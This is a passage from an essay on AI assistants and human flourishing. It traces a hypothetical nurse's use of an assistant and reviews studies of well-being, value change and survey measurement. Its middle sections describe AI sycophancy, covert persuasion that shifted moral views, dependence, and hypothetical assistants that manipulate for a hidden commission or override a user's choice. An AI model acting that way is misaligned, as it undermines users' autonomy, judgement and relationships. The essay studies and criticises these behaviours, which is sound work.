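Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the groups did not reliably differ, and scores were roughly back to their starting level. Everyone had talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on people's own reports of having followed the advice.

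These results count against the idea that one helpful-sounding conversation makes people happier for weeks. They are weaker evidence about whether people lived closer to their values, because nobody measured that. Someone who took the chatbot's advice and finally told his brother about a debt might have been honest, as he wants to be, but slept badly for two weeks, and his score would reflect only the bad sleep.

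Much of the other research on AI and well-being has the same limitation. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot felt happier than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal, but the study measured happiness at that moment. *Future You* (2025) tested conversations with an AI-generated version of the participant's future self, delivered by text, voice or animated avatar. Scores for hope and for feeling connected to one's future self rose in all three groups and did not change in the control group. With the avatar, hope rose from 5.33 to 5.71. Feeling closer to one's future self might well encourage people to act on long-term values, but the study took these measurements before participants had time to do so. The Flourish trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* also focused on well-being.

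Health coaching trials measure what people do. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, includes a year-long randomised trial that compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. About one person in eight in each group lost at least 4 per cent of their weight and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week. More people completed the AI programme, 64 per cent against 50. This is good evidence that software can match human coaches over a year, but without an untreated group the trial doesn't show how much either programme helped. The trial judged success by weight, exercise and blood sugar. These measures would not show whether a participant had achieved a personal aim, such as having the energy to dance at a wedding.

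### A coach that people felt answerable to

Schimpf and colleagues came closest to measuring progress on people's own values. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to three groups and asked everyone to set three goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. Another first answered written questions about their background, what energised them and their priorities. The third discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

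Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The chatbot group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group without support 3.02. The chatbot group reliably outscored the group without support (d = 0.33) but not the questionnaire group (d = 0.08). Only 323 people remained in the analysis. Many others had abandoned the questionnaire, which had a 20-minute minimum, so those who finished it may have been unusually determined. Their determination could have hidden some benefit of the chatbot.

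Schimpf and colleagues expected the conversation to help people find goals closer to their own values, but self-concordance was about the same in all three groups. Everyone had picked their own goals, which perhaps left little room to improve the fit. Leon did make people feel more accountable, as if someone would check on them, and those who felt more accountable reported more progress.

Accountability fits poorly with an assistant that is supposed to serve a person's own values. It resembles the outside pressure that lowers a self-concordance score, and at the follow-up, people who felt more accountable had slightly less self-concordant goals (a correlation of −0.15). Ana might keep her promise about dinner because she doesn't want to disappoint a chatbot, which would be a poor reason to keep it. The same motive would work equally well for a goal she had come to resent.

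One unplanned result is more promising. Leon had instructions to follow people's own priorities if they resisted the focus on careers, and 40 per cent of the goals in its group had nothing to do with work, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in the other groups. People who set at least one such goal had more self-concordant goals than others who talked to Leon. These people chose to talk about more than work, so the difference may come from them rather than from the conversation. Still, if an assistant kept Ana on the subject of her career, she might never mention dinner.

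### Three months with Ana

The evidence supports a fairly modest plan for Ana. In the first week, she and the assistant turn "Waking Presence" into a goal she can check, which is to be home and awake at dinner at least three weekdays a week, up from one now. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) cites the theory behind this step, which recommends goals that are specific and demanding but within reach. The assistant asks why she wants this and pays attention to signs of guilt as well as love in her answer. She writes the if-then plan about late requests in her own words and rehearses it.

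The assistant then looks for obstacles. With her permission, it searches for other jobs and finds the clinic post, which requires a certificate in wound care that she doesn't have. It fills in the course application for her. Together they draft a request to her manager for fixed shifts until the course ends, and she practises what she will say because she will have to handle the manager's reply alone. It teaches her how the hospital calculates overtime, since she wants to spot mistakes on her payslip herself. It also shows her the terms and deadline of the night post, and she decides not to pursue it.

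In the second month, the plan partly fails. Ana turns down two late shifts but gets home too tired to talk. When the assistant asks how the evenings went, she says she was scrolling on her phone while her daughter ate. A system that counted only dinners would have reported success. They change the goal to two dinners a week with the phone in another room and a short nap beforehand. The manager has refused fixed shifts, and the rota is a social condition that better habits on Ana's part won't change, so the assistant finds out whether other nurses can make the same request together.

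By the end of the third month, she has had two good dinners most weeks and is halfway through the course. She still worries about rent and is no more cheerful than before. The measures that Luettgau and colleagues used would probably show no benefit from the assistant, but it has helped her by the standard she set in the first week and revised in the second month. A scale on which she defined her own levels of success could record how much. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because her daughter's school play ended in week six and the evenings got quieter. She turns off the reminders to see whether the dinners continue.

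## Telling help apart from manipulation, flattery and dependence

If the dinners stop now that Ana has turned off the reminders, she may have been relying on the assistant more than she realised. Even if they continue, she could wonder whose idea they were, because the assistant helped word the value behind them. To judge the assistant fairly, we need a way to tell help from influence that only looks like help.

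### Five readings of one sentence

Suppose that when Ana was considering the night post, the assistant had told her, "If you take it, you'll lose evenings with your children that you can't get back." The sentence is true. Depending on why the assistant produced it and what else it did, it could belong to any of these kinds of influence:

- Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind with reasons they can examine and reject. The assistant shows Ana the rota, mentions the extra pay as well and leaves the decision to her.
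- Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose. Ana's hospital pays the assistant's maker to discourage transfers, so the assistant waits until she is upset about her daughter before it mentions the evenings.
- Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Ana has hinted that she wants to stay where she is, and the assistant would have praised the night post if she had hinted the opposite.
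- Dependence is reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to manage alone, at a cost to them. Ana treats the sentence as a verdict because she no longer trusts herself with such decisions.
- Paternalism is interference with someone's choice for their own good and without their consent. The assistant offers the sentence as its reason for not sending her application.

Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is not properly informed or voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even an informed and voluntary choice. If Ana had misread the rota and thought the shift ended at ten, holding the application until the assistant could tell her would be soft paternalism. If she had understood the rota and the assistant held the application because it thought evenings mattered more, that would be hard paternalism.

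The kinds can overlap, since a company might use flattery to make people dependent. A grader could not tell which kind it was from the sentence alone. They would also need to know what the assistant was trying to achieve, what it left out and what Ana already believed.

### Four tests for a change of values

Suppose instead that, after three months of conversations, Ana had put her career ahead of her evenings and taken the night post. People often change their values for good reasons, so the change alone isn't evidence of manipulation. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Four tests could help distinguish them.

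Openness requires that Ana knew something was influencing her, how it worked and whose purpose it served. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites an argument that devices for changing people's preferences without their awareness are wrong because they interfere with autonomy. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not. An assistant that earned an undisclosed commission from the hospital's recruiters would fail the openness test.

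Reflective endorsement requires that Ana still approve of the change after thinking it over, knowing the relevant facts, including how it happened. Her answer is better evidence if she gives it some weeks later and away from the assistant.

Reversibility requires that she can go back, as she could if she tried a month of nights before resigning from her present job. But many good changes are hard to undo, such as having a child or entering a monastery, so reversibility works better as a precaution than as a standard of legitimacy. The harder a change is to reverse, the more evidence an assistant should have before encouraging it.

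The last test is whether the new value corrects an error that Ana can recognise. She might have assumed her children needed her at dinner, then learned that they would much rather have her at breakfast. That correction is a good sign because she can check it with them. An explanation such as "I used to be afraid of ambition" is harder to check, as are the trader's reasons for becoming a monk.

### When the manipulator also produces the approval

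A skilled manipulator would make sure Ana approved. If an assistant can change what she values, it can probably also change what she concludes on reflection, and it can supply the "error" she believes she has corrected. She would then pass two of the four tests while answering sincerely.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong how immoral they found situations such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed four of the situations with each person, arguing for leniency if the person's rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Two weeks later, the average of the ratings it had argued down had fallen from 7.48 to 6.81. Among the 26 people who had given low ratings that it argued up, the average of those ratings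 had risen from 3.19 to 4.67. Participants found this chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to change their views.

The study is small, and it measured what people noticed only indirectly. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. If they are right, the same system can make people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions, and their later agreement is poor evidence that it helped them see more clearly.

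One of several replies is to judge how a change came about as well as its result. The philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own only if they would not have resisted the process that produced it, had they paid attention to that process. Ana might like the night post and still be furious to learn about the commission. This test would expose many manipulators, but not one who had also convinced her that a little secret pressure was good for her.

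She could also set limits before the conversations begin. *Recognising the importance of preference change* uses the term "preference-change preferences" for a person's views about which ways of being influenced are acceptable. Ana might let the assistant correct her facts and point out contradictions, but forbid it to bring up her children when she is exhausted. Someone she trusts could later compare the transcripts with her list. However, she can't foresee every technique, and a person's earlier judgment isn't always better than their later judgment. The woman who keeps house for her brother, for example, might have ruled out any talk of school.

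Software also allows a check that nobody can run on a human adviser. An auditor could replay Ana's side of the conversations to two copies of the assistant, one whose maker profits if she changes jobs and one whose maker profits if she stays. If the advice shifts toward whichever choice profits the maker, her approval of it should count for very little.

A defender of endorsement might reply that the objection also applies to parents and teachers, who shape the standards by which we later judge their influence. Few of us conclude from this that all our values are fake. That is fair, but children usually grow up among many people who want different things for them, while someone who takes every important question to a single assistant has fewer competing influences. Ana's endorsement is therefore stronger evidence if it survives conversations with her sister, her colleagues and others whom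 the assistant doesn't control.

### Guidance that the user authorises

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals.

The same feature can be help or an imposition, depending on who chose it. Suppose Ana tells the assistant on Sunday to wait an hour before sending any message in which she accepts an extra shift. On Thursday she wants to accept at once, and the assistant makes her wait. This blocks what she wants at that moment, but she made the rule and can cancel it. If the company had introduced the delay for all nurses because it believed that tired people choose badly, the delay would be an imposition, even if it did Ana as much good.

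Laukkonen and colleagues worry that a system can have hidden assumptions about the good life built in and push users towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness, but they do not conclude that every preference should be satisfied. Their distinction deals with that danger when the user has clearly made a decision. It is less helpful when Ana's only consent was a box she ticked in her first minute with the app, or when she authorised the goal but not the method. For example, she asked for help getting home in time for dinner, but not for the assistant to hide her manager's messages until the next morning.

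### How often people hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people choose to discuss with an AI assistant, whereas in experiments researchers usually decide the topic. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, used the company's own models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the team mostly measured the potential for these distortions.

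The scale for value judgements has four levels. At the lowest, the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the highest, users systematically hand moral judgement over to it, as when someone says they trust only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the highest level. Moderate or severe distortion of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software development. An assistant like Ana's would mostly discuss relationships and lifestyle.

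In the moderate and severe cases of distorted value judgement, Claude often judged someone's character after hearing one side of the story, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users had nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. This looks more like flattery and dependence than manipulation, since there is little sign that Claude was pursuing a purpose of its own.

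In that week's conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no user whose value judgement had demonstrably become distorted. But they could detect this only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so the result is weak reassurance. They did find people who regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The classifications are also approximate. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale even random guesses would often be that close.

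The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had already acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. This is a good reason to ask for Ana's endorsement some time after the conversation. Asking later would not catch everything, because people who had come to believe something false through the AI still gave above-average ratings.

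### What flattery does to people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

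In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After a single conversation, the people it endorsed felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Some people called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

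Another experiment tested whether being open about AI authorship protects people from flattery. The researchers showed 801 people an AI-written reply but told some of them that a person had written it. Participants who knew it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. This suggests that labelling a system as AI offers little protection. The researchers did not warn participants that the reply was designed to flatter them, and such a warning might work better.

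Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so disapproval may explain some of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The researchers chose personal matters in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep, and the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about them.

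People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions was also slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The agreeable chatbot made no reliable difference to how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them or how open they were to being wrong. The effects were small after three weeks, and nobody knows whether they grow. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) also points out that the main results compare one chatbot with another, although the study included a group without a chatbot. The results are therefore better evidence of the harm from flattery than of the harm from using a chatbot at all.

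In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

That result makes it harder to rely on user authorisation. If Ana picks the flattering assistant, refusing to provide it starts to look like hard paternalism, but using it may gradually make talking to her sister feel like more effort. A developer could tell her what such assistants have done to other users and then let her choose again. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such information changes people's choices, but they doubt that measures aimed at users will be enough without changes to the models.

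### When reliance becomes dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence, which means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it, and problematic use, which is compulsive and has harmful consequences. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to one kind of topic.

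The people who used a chatbot longest each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and they socialised less, even after adjusting for where they started on these measures. But they chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led to more use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how people would have fared without one.

The researchers did assign the topics at random, so that comparison is more useful here. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but they were less emotionally dependent and used the chatbot less compulsively. The differences faded among heavy users. Talking about what matters in one's life doesn't seem to create dependence by itself, at least in short daily sessions.

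Some reliance is also harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters or act on their values. Ana could safely forget how to format a job application, but it would be much worse if she lost the habit of asking whether her manager's requests were fair.

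VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, describe products that help up to some threshold and do harm beyond it. They want AI systems to send users back to other people more often, and to ask users from time to time whether they would be better off doing something else. For Ana, that could mean suggesting that she talk to her sister before the next long conversation about work. The advice is less useful to people who have nobody to call. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support had collapsed. An assistant would have to help these users find company before it could sensibly withdraw.

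Turning off the reminders is a reasonable trial for Ana, but the result needs careful interpretation. Many people would oversleep without an alarm clock, and we don't usually worry that they depend on it. If the dinners stop, she should ask whether she forgot or no longer feels able to refuse her manager without the assistant's encouragement.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on covert persuasion comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot,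 and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was small, at 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards. Covert argument was therefore far less effective than sustained open argument. People in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

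This is reassuring about one kind of hidden campaign, but there are reasons to doubt it carries over to personal values. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the topic. Ana's assistant is meant to discuss what she cares about, so it would have a chance to influence her almost every day. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. An assistant that helps someone think through a career can argue at length without seeming to change the subject.

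Bias in personal advice would also be harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more politicised over time. But good personal advice should differ between users, so an assistant that emphasised money to Ana and free time to her colleague might be steering them or responding to their differences.

Other considerations suggest personal values could be harder to shift. The researchers chose basic income partly because many Americans have no settled opinion on it, whereas Ana has years of experience of what her evenings mean to her. More opportunities to manipulate someone might not help much either. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Teng and colleagues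 did find lasting shifts after short conversations, but the conversations were long enough to argue a case and concerned other people's conduct rather than how participants wanted to live. No experiment described here has tested months of quiet steering by an assistant that knows a person's values and whose job is to talk about them.

### When a value shrinks to a number

People can also lose touch with their values when nobody is trying to mislead them. In value collapse, a person drifts from a rich set of values to thin goals that are easy to optimise. Edelman and colleagues list this as one result of building systems around preferences, and say the goals people drift towards are easy to measure rather than meaningful.

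Ana came close to this when she got home in time for dinner but spent it on her phone. If her value had collapsed, she would have stopped minding the phone. She would have looked at a row of ticks, felt that she was living by "Waking Presence" and perhaps recommended the assistant to her friends.

Most of the tests would miss this, since the assistant hid nothing, Ana approves of the result, and she could change the goal whenever she liked. The error test does better, because she could not name any mistake she corrected when she stopped caring whether she was listening.

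Simple targets are not always a sign of collapse. Someone who has given up drinking may count sober days for years and still know what the number stands for. The difference shows when the number no longer reflects the value, as happened on the evening with the phone. An assistant could keep Ana's original card next to the tally and occasionally ask her what her daughter talked about at dinner.

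## Survey measures of flourishing and how they are validated

A count of good dinners shows how Ana is doing on one of her values, but it would miss harm elsewhere in her life and couldn't be used to compare her with people who care about other things. To measure how well a person's whole life is going, researchers usually use questionnaires in which people rate several parts of their lives.

### How VanderWeele built his questionnaire

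*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how researchers usually build a survey measure of flourishing. They define the construct, the thing they want to measure but cannot observe directly. They then write or borrow questions, decide how to score the answers, and test whether the scores behave as expected.

In *Human Flourishing*, VanderWeele accepts that no questionnaire can cover everything in his broad definition of flourishing, so he looks for domains that almost everyone wants and that people want for their own sake. He chooses happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships, and adds financial stability because it helps sustain the other five. He leaves out spiritual well-being because traditions understand it so differently, although many religious people would put it first.

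He took most of his 12 questions from existing surveys, partly because other researchers already used them widely and had tested some of them. Each domain has two questions, which people answer from 0 to 10. For example:

- Happiness: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"
- Meaning: "I understand my purpose in life."
- Character: a statement about always being able to put off happiness today in order to be happier in future.
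- Relationships: "I am content with my friendships and relationships."
- Financial stability: "How often do you worry about safety, food, or housing?"

On the last question, 10 means never worrying, so a higher number is better on every question. The score for each domain is the average of its two answers, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Suppose Ana answers the questions before she starts using the assistant and again three months later. Her two relationship answers rise from 6 and 5 to 7 and 7, and nothing else changes. The last column shows the case where she took the night post instead.

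| Domain | At the start | Three months with the assistant | Three months in the night post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Health | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Meaning | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Character | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Relationships | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Financial stability | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| **Average of all six** | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| **Average without finances** | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The night job slightly raises her overall score because her gain in financial stability is larger than her losses in health and relationships combined. Some researchers use a ten-question version without the financial items, and the job lowers her score on that version. VanderWeele cautions that the overall score is only an average and recommends reporting the domains separately.

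### Other questionnaires

Many surveys ask only the life-satisfaction question. Others use a longer questionnaire based on a different theory, such as psychologist Carol Ryff's scales or the PERMA model of Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology. VanderWeele and Teubner list the dimensions of both.

| Measure | What people rate | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Single life-satisfaction question | Life as a whole | Which parts are going well or badly |
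| Ryff's scales | Purpose, personal growth, self-acceptance, relationships, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings | Physical health, money, everyday mood |
| PERMA | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, achievement | Character, money, autonomy |
| VanderWeele's 12 questions | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial stability | Autonomy, personal growth, community |

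VanderWeele's questionnaire has no questions about autonomy, which matters when assessing AI assistants. If Ana let the assistant make all her decisions and was content with the results, her score could rise. Ryff's autonomy questions would be more likely to show that she had stopped deciding for herself. VanderWeele's 12 questions also don't cover the contexts in which a person lives, although his definition of flourishing includes them. He uses a separate questionnaire for communities, which covers topics such as leadership and belonging.

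### The Global Flourishing Study

The 12 questions are central to the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey led by researchers at Harvard and Baylor University, with Gallup collecting the data. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round, which covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. Each sample roughly represents the adult population of its country or territory. The places surveyed contain about half of the world's people, but none is a low-income country. The researchers intend to survey the same people every year for five years to follow changes within individuals.

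Indonesia had the highest average score, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. Across countries, scores were about 7.0 among adults under 50 and rose to 7.4 among those aged 80 or over. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had found that young adults did better than middle-aged ones. VanderWeele and colleagues conclude that young people are probably doing worse than they used to, though only later rounds of the survey can show whether today's young adults will do better as they age.

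People with an employer averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. Those who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never attended. These figures compare different people at one time, so they do not show that getting a job or attending services would raise a person's score. Adults who remembered being abused as children scored lower in every country where the researchers asked about abuse.

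*Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) adds mainland China, which brings the first-round total to 207,919 people and the coverage to about two-thirds of the world's population. About 62 per cent answered the second round and 54 per cent the third, with rates ranging from 85 per cent in China to 13 per cent in Hong Kong. Those who missed the second round were younger and less educated, and had scored 0.1 points lower in the first. The researchers give more weight to the kinds of people who tend to drop out, but the weighted second-round sample was still more educated than the first.

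### Where the rankings disagree

Richer countries do not consistently score higher on flourishing. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* reports an average flourishing score of 7.19 in Tanzania, where income per person is $1,326, and 7.11 in the United States, where it is $80,412. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in life. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that declining religious practice may be part of the explanation, and do not conclude that economic growth destroys meaning.

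The best-known international ranking, in the World Happiness Report, uses Cantril's ladder. This question asks people to imagine a ladder with their best possible life at the top and their worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people answering the question thought mainly about money and status.

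Researchers compared the ladder with the life-satisfaction question, using the first round of the Global Flourishing Study. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction was more strongly correlated than the ladder with the other 11 flourishing questions. The average correlation in the United States was 0.60 for life satisfaction and 0.55 for the ladder, and in the Philippines it was 0.36 and 0.23. They had expected the ladder to be more closely related to financial worries, but life satisfaction was more closely related to them in 14 countries. They think that ranking countries by life satisfaction would draw attention away from places such as Sweden and towards Indonesia and the Philippines.

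This is good evidence that life satisfaction is the better substitute for the full questionnaire when a survey has room for only one question. It is weaker evidence that life satisfaction better measures how well people's lives are going, because that conclusion depends on the other 11 questions being the right standard.

Measures of flourishing can also disagree. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* (Shiba, Cowden et al., 2022) ranked 162 countries using a different set of questions. New Zealand, Ireland and Australia ranked highest for flourishing, while Denmark and Finland, both in the top three on the ladder, came 13th and 22nd. In the Global Flourishing Study, Australia came 16th out of 22 countries.

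### Reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers often estimate this with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to the different questions rise and fall together. If every question varies equally, k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.88 for VanderWeele's 12-question questionnaire in the second round of the Global Flourishing Study, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.38 between questions. Alpha ranged from 0.75 in Nigeria to 0.94 in Japan.

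A high alpha can be misleading. If some people give high numbers to everything, their answers will be correlated whatever the questions are about. A questionnaire about separate parts of life should produce some weak correlations, since a person can be healthy but poor. Alpha also doesn't show whether people would give the same answers next week. To find out, researchers have to ask them again. *Psychometric properties of the Flourishing scale in Greek adult population* reports satisfactory results from doing this with a different questionnaire.

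Even good reliability leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Scores in the first round had a standard deviation of 1.67, so with a reliability of 0.88, the standard error of an individual score is:

1.67 × √(1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.58

A comparison of two scores includes the error in both, so Ana's overall score would have to change by about 1.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. It rose by only 0.25. An average over many users is much more precise, so the questionnaire is better suited to judging a product than to judging its effect on Ana.

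### Evidence of validity

A questionnaire that asked Ana for her shoe size 12 times would be very reliable, but it would not measure flourishing. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and supports the use that people make of its scores. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

- The questions should cover the construct. A flourishing questionnaire with nothing about relationships would fail on this count.
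- People should understand the questions as intended. *Measuring positive mental health and flourishing in Denmark* shows why researchers need to check. Danes who talked through a widely used questionnaire criticised it and found some questions hard to understand, yet its scores did well in statistical tests.
- The answers should group together as the theory predicts. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for sets of answers that rise and fall together. In a survey of 1,217 Korean adults, *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* found that happiness, mental health and meaning clustered closely but that the questionnaire as a whole measured more than one thing.
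- Scores should be strongly related to other measures of the same construct and less so to measures of different ones. Alexandrova and Haybron give the example of a five-question life-satisfaction scale. Among 53 older people in Illinois, scores had a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from long interviews, which psychologists consider adequate.
- Scores should predict later events that the construct ought to affect, and should change when people's lives do.

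Evidence that a questionnaire is valid always concerns a particular use. A questionnaire that distinguishes thriving communities from struggling ones may not be sensitive enough to detect an app's effects over six weeks.

### When people use the numbers differently

Two people who feel equally happy may rate their happiness differently, one as 6 and the other as 8. To study this problem, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). These questions ask everyone to rate the same thing, such as the life of a person in a short description. If one worker rates that life 5 and another rates it 7, the first probably gives lower numbers in general. The researchers found large differences in how people used the scale, which were related to their demographic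 characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard findings about who is better off.

The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way when rating a stranger's life or a neutral image as when rating their own life. Ana might judge strangers generously and herself harshly, and calibration questions would not fully reveal that.

Habits of answering can also differ between countries. The 2026 methods paper on the Global Flourishing Study found unusually high or low answers across many questions in Japan and Poland, which may reflect such habits. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that a habit of choosing middling numbers fully explains Japan's low scores, because the pattern remains when they reduce the answers to two categories. Modesty could still lower the scores, however. The researchers warn against ranking countries by their average scores.

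Translation adds to the difficulty because a question's meaning can change between languages. Before the study began, interviewers in 22 countries asked people to explain some of the questions in their own words. In almost every country, people understood the question about giving up some happiness now as being about sacrifice, but the few Egyptians interviewed explained it in such different ways that the researchers could not find a common meaning. Statistical tests show that the 12 questions do not work identically across countries, but work similarly enough for some comparisons.

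### Is the step from 6 to 7 the same as from 7 to 8?

Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, but people's answers only show an order. Suppose two users of one assistant both rate their happiness at 7, and two users of another rate theirs at 5 and 8. The first pair has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 represents three times as much happiness as each lower step, the 8 should count as 10, and the second pair has the higher average, 7.5 against 7.

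In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang reversed standard results from nine areas of happiness research using assumptions about the spacing that they considered plausible. Changing the numbers cannot reverse which of two groups has the higher average score if one group has at least as large a share of people at or above every point on the scale. But people who choose the same number can still differ in how happy they are, so even that pattern does not guarantee that the group is happier on average.

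In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reply with evidence about behaviour. They followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that those less satisfied with a job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it. Each step down the satisfaction scale went with roughly the same increase in the chance of leaving. This makes very uneven spacing between the points on the scale less plausible, but does not rule it out, because the chance of leaving a job need not rise in proportion to unhappiness.

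Other researchers use different methods. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing the happiness of the middle person in each group, since stretching parts of the scale cannot change who is in the middle. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) used the time people take to answer, on the theory that people answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two categories. Their results mostly supported the conclusions of the usual methods but contradicted some of the assumptions behind those methods.

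Averages therefore still have some value despite Bond and Lang's objection. The objection is most damaging when groups differ slightly in their averages but more in their spread, as they might if an assistant delighted some users and made others miserable.

### Adapting to bad conditions

The woman who keeps house for her brother might rate her life an 8. If she has learned to expect little, her answer may be sincere and still not show what she lacks.

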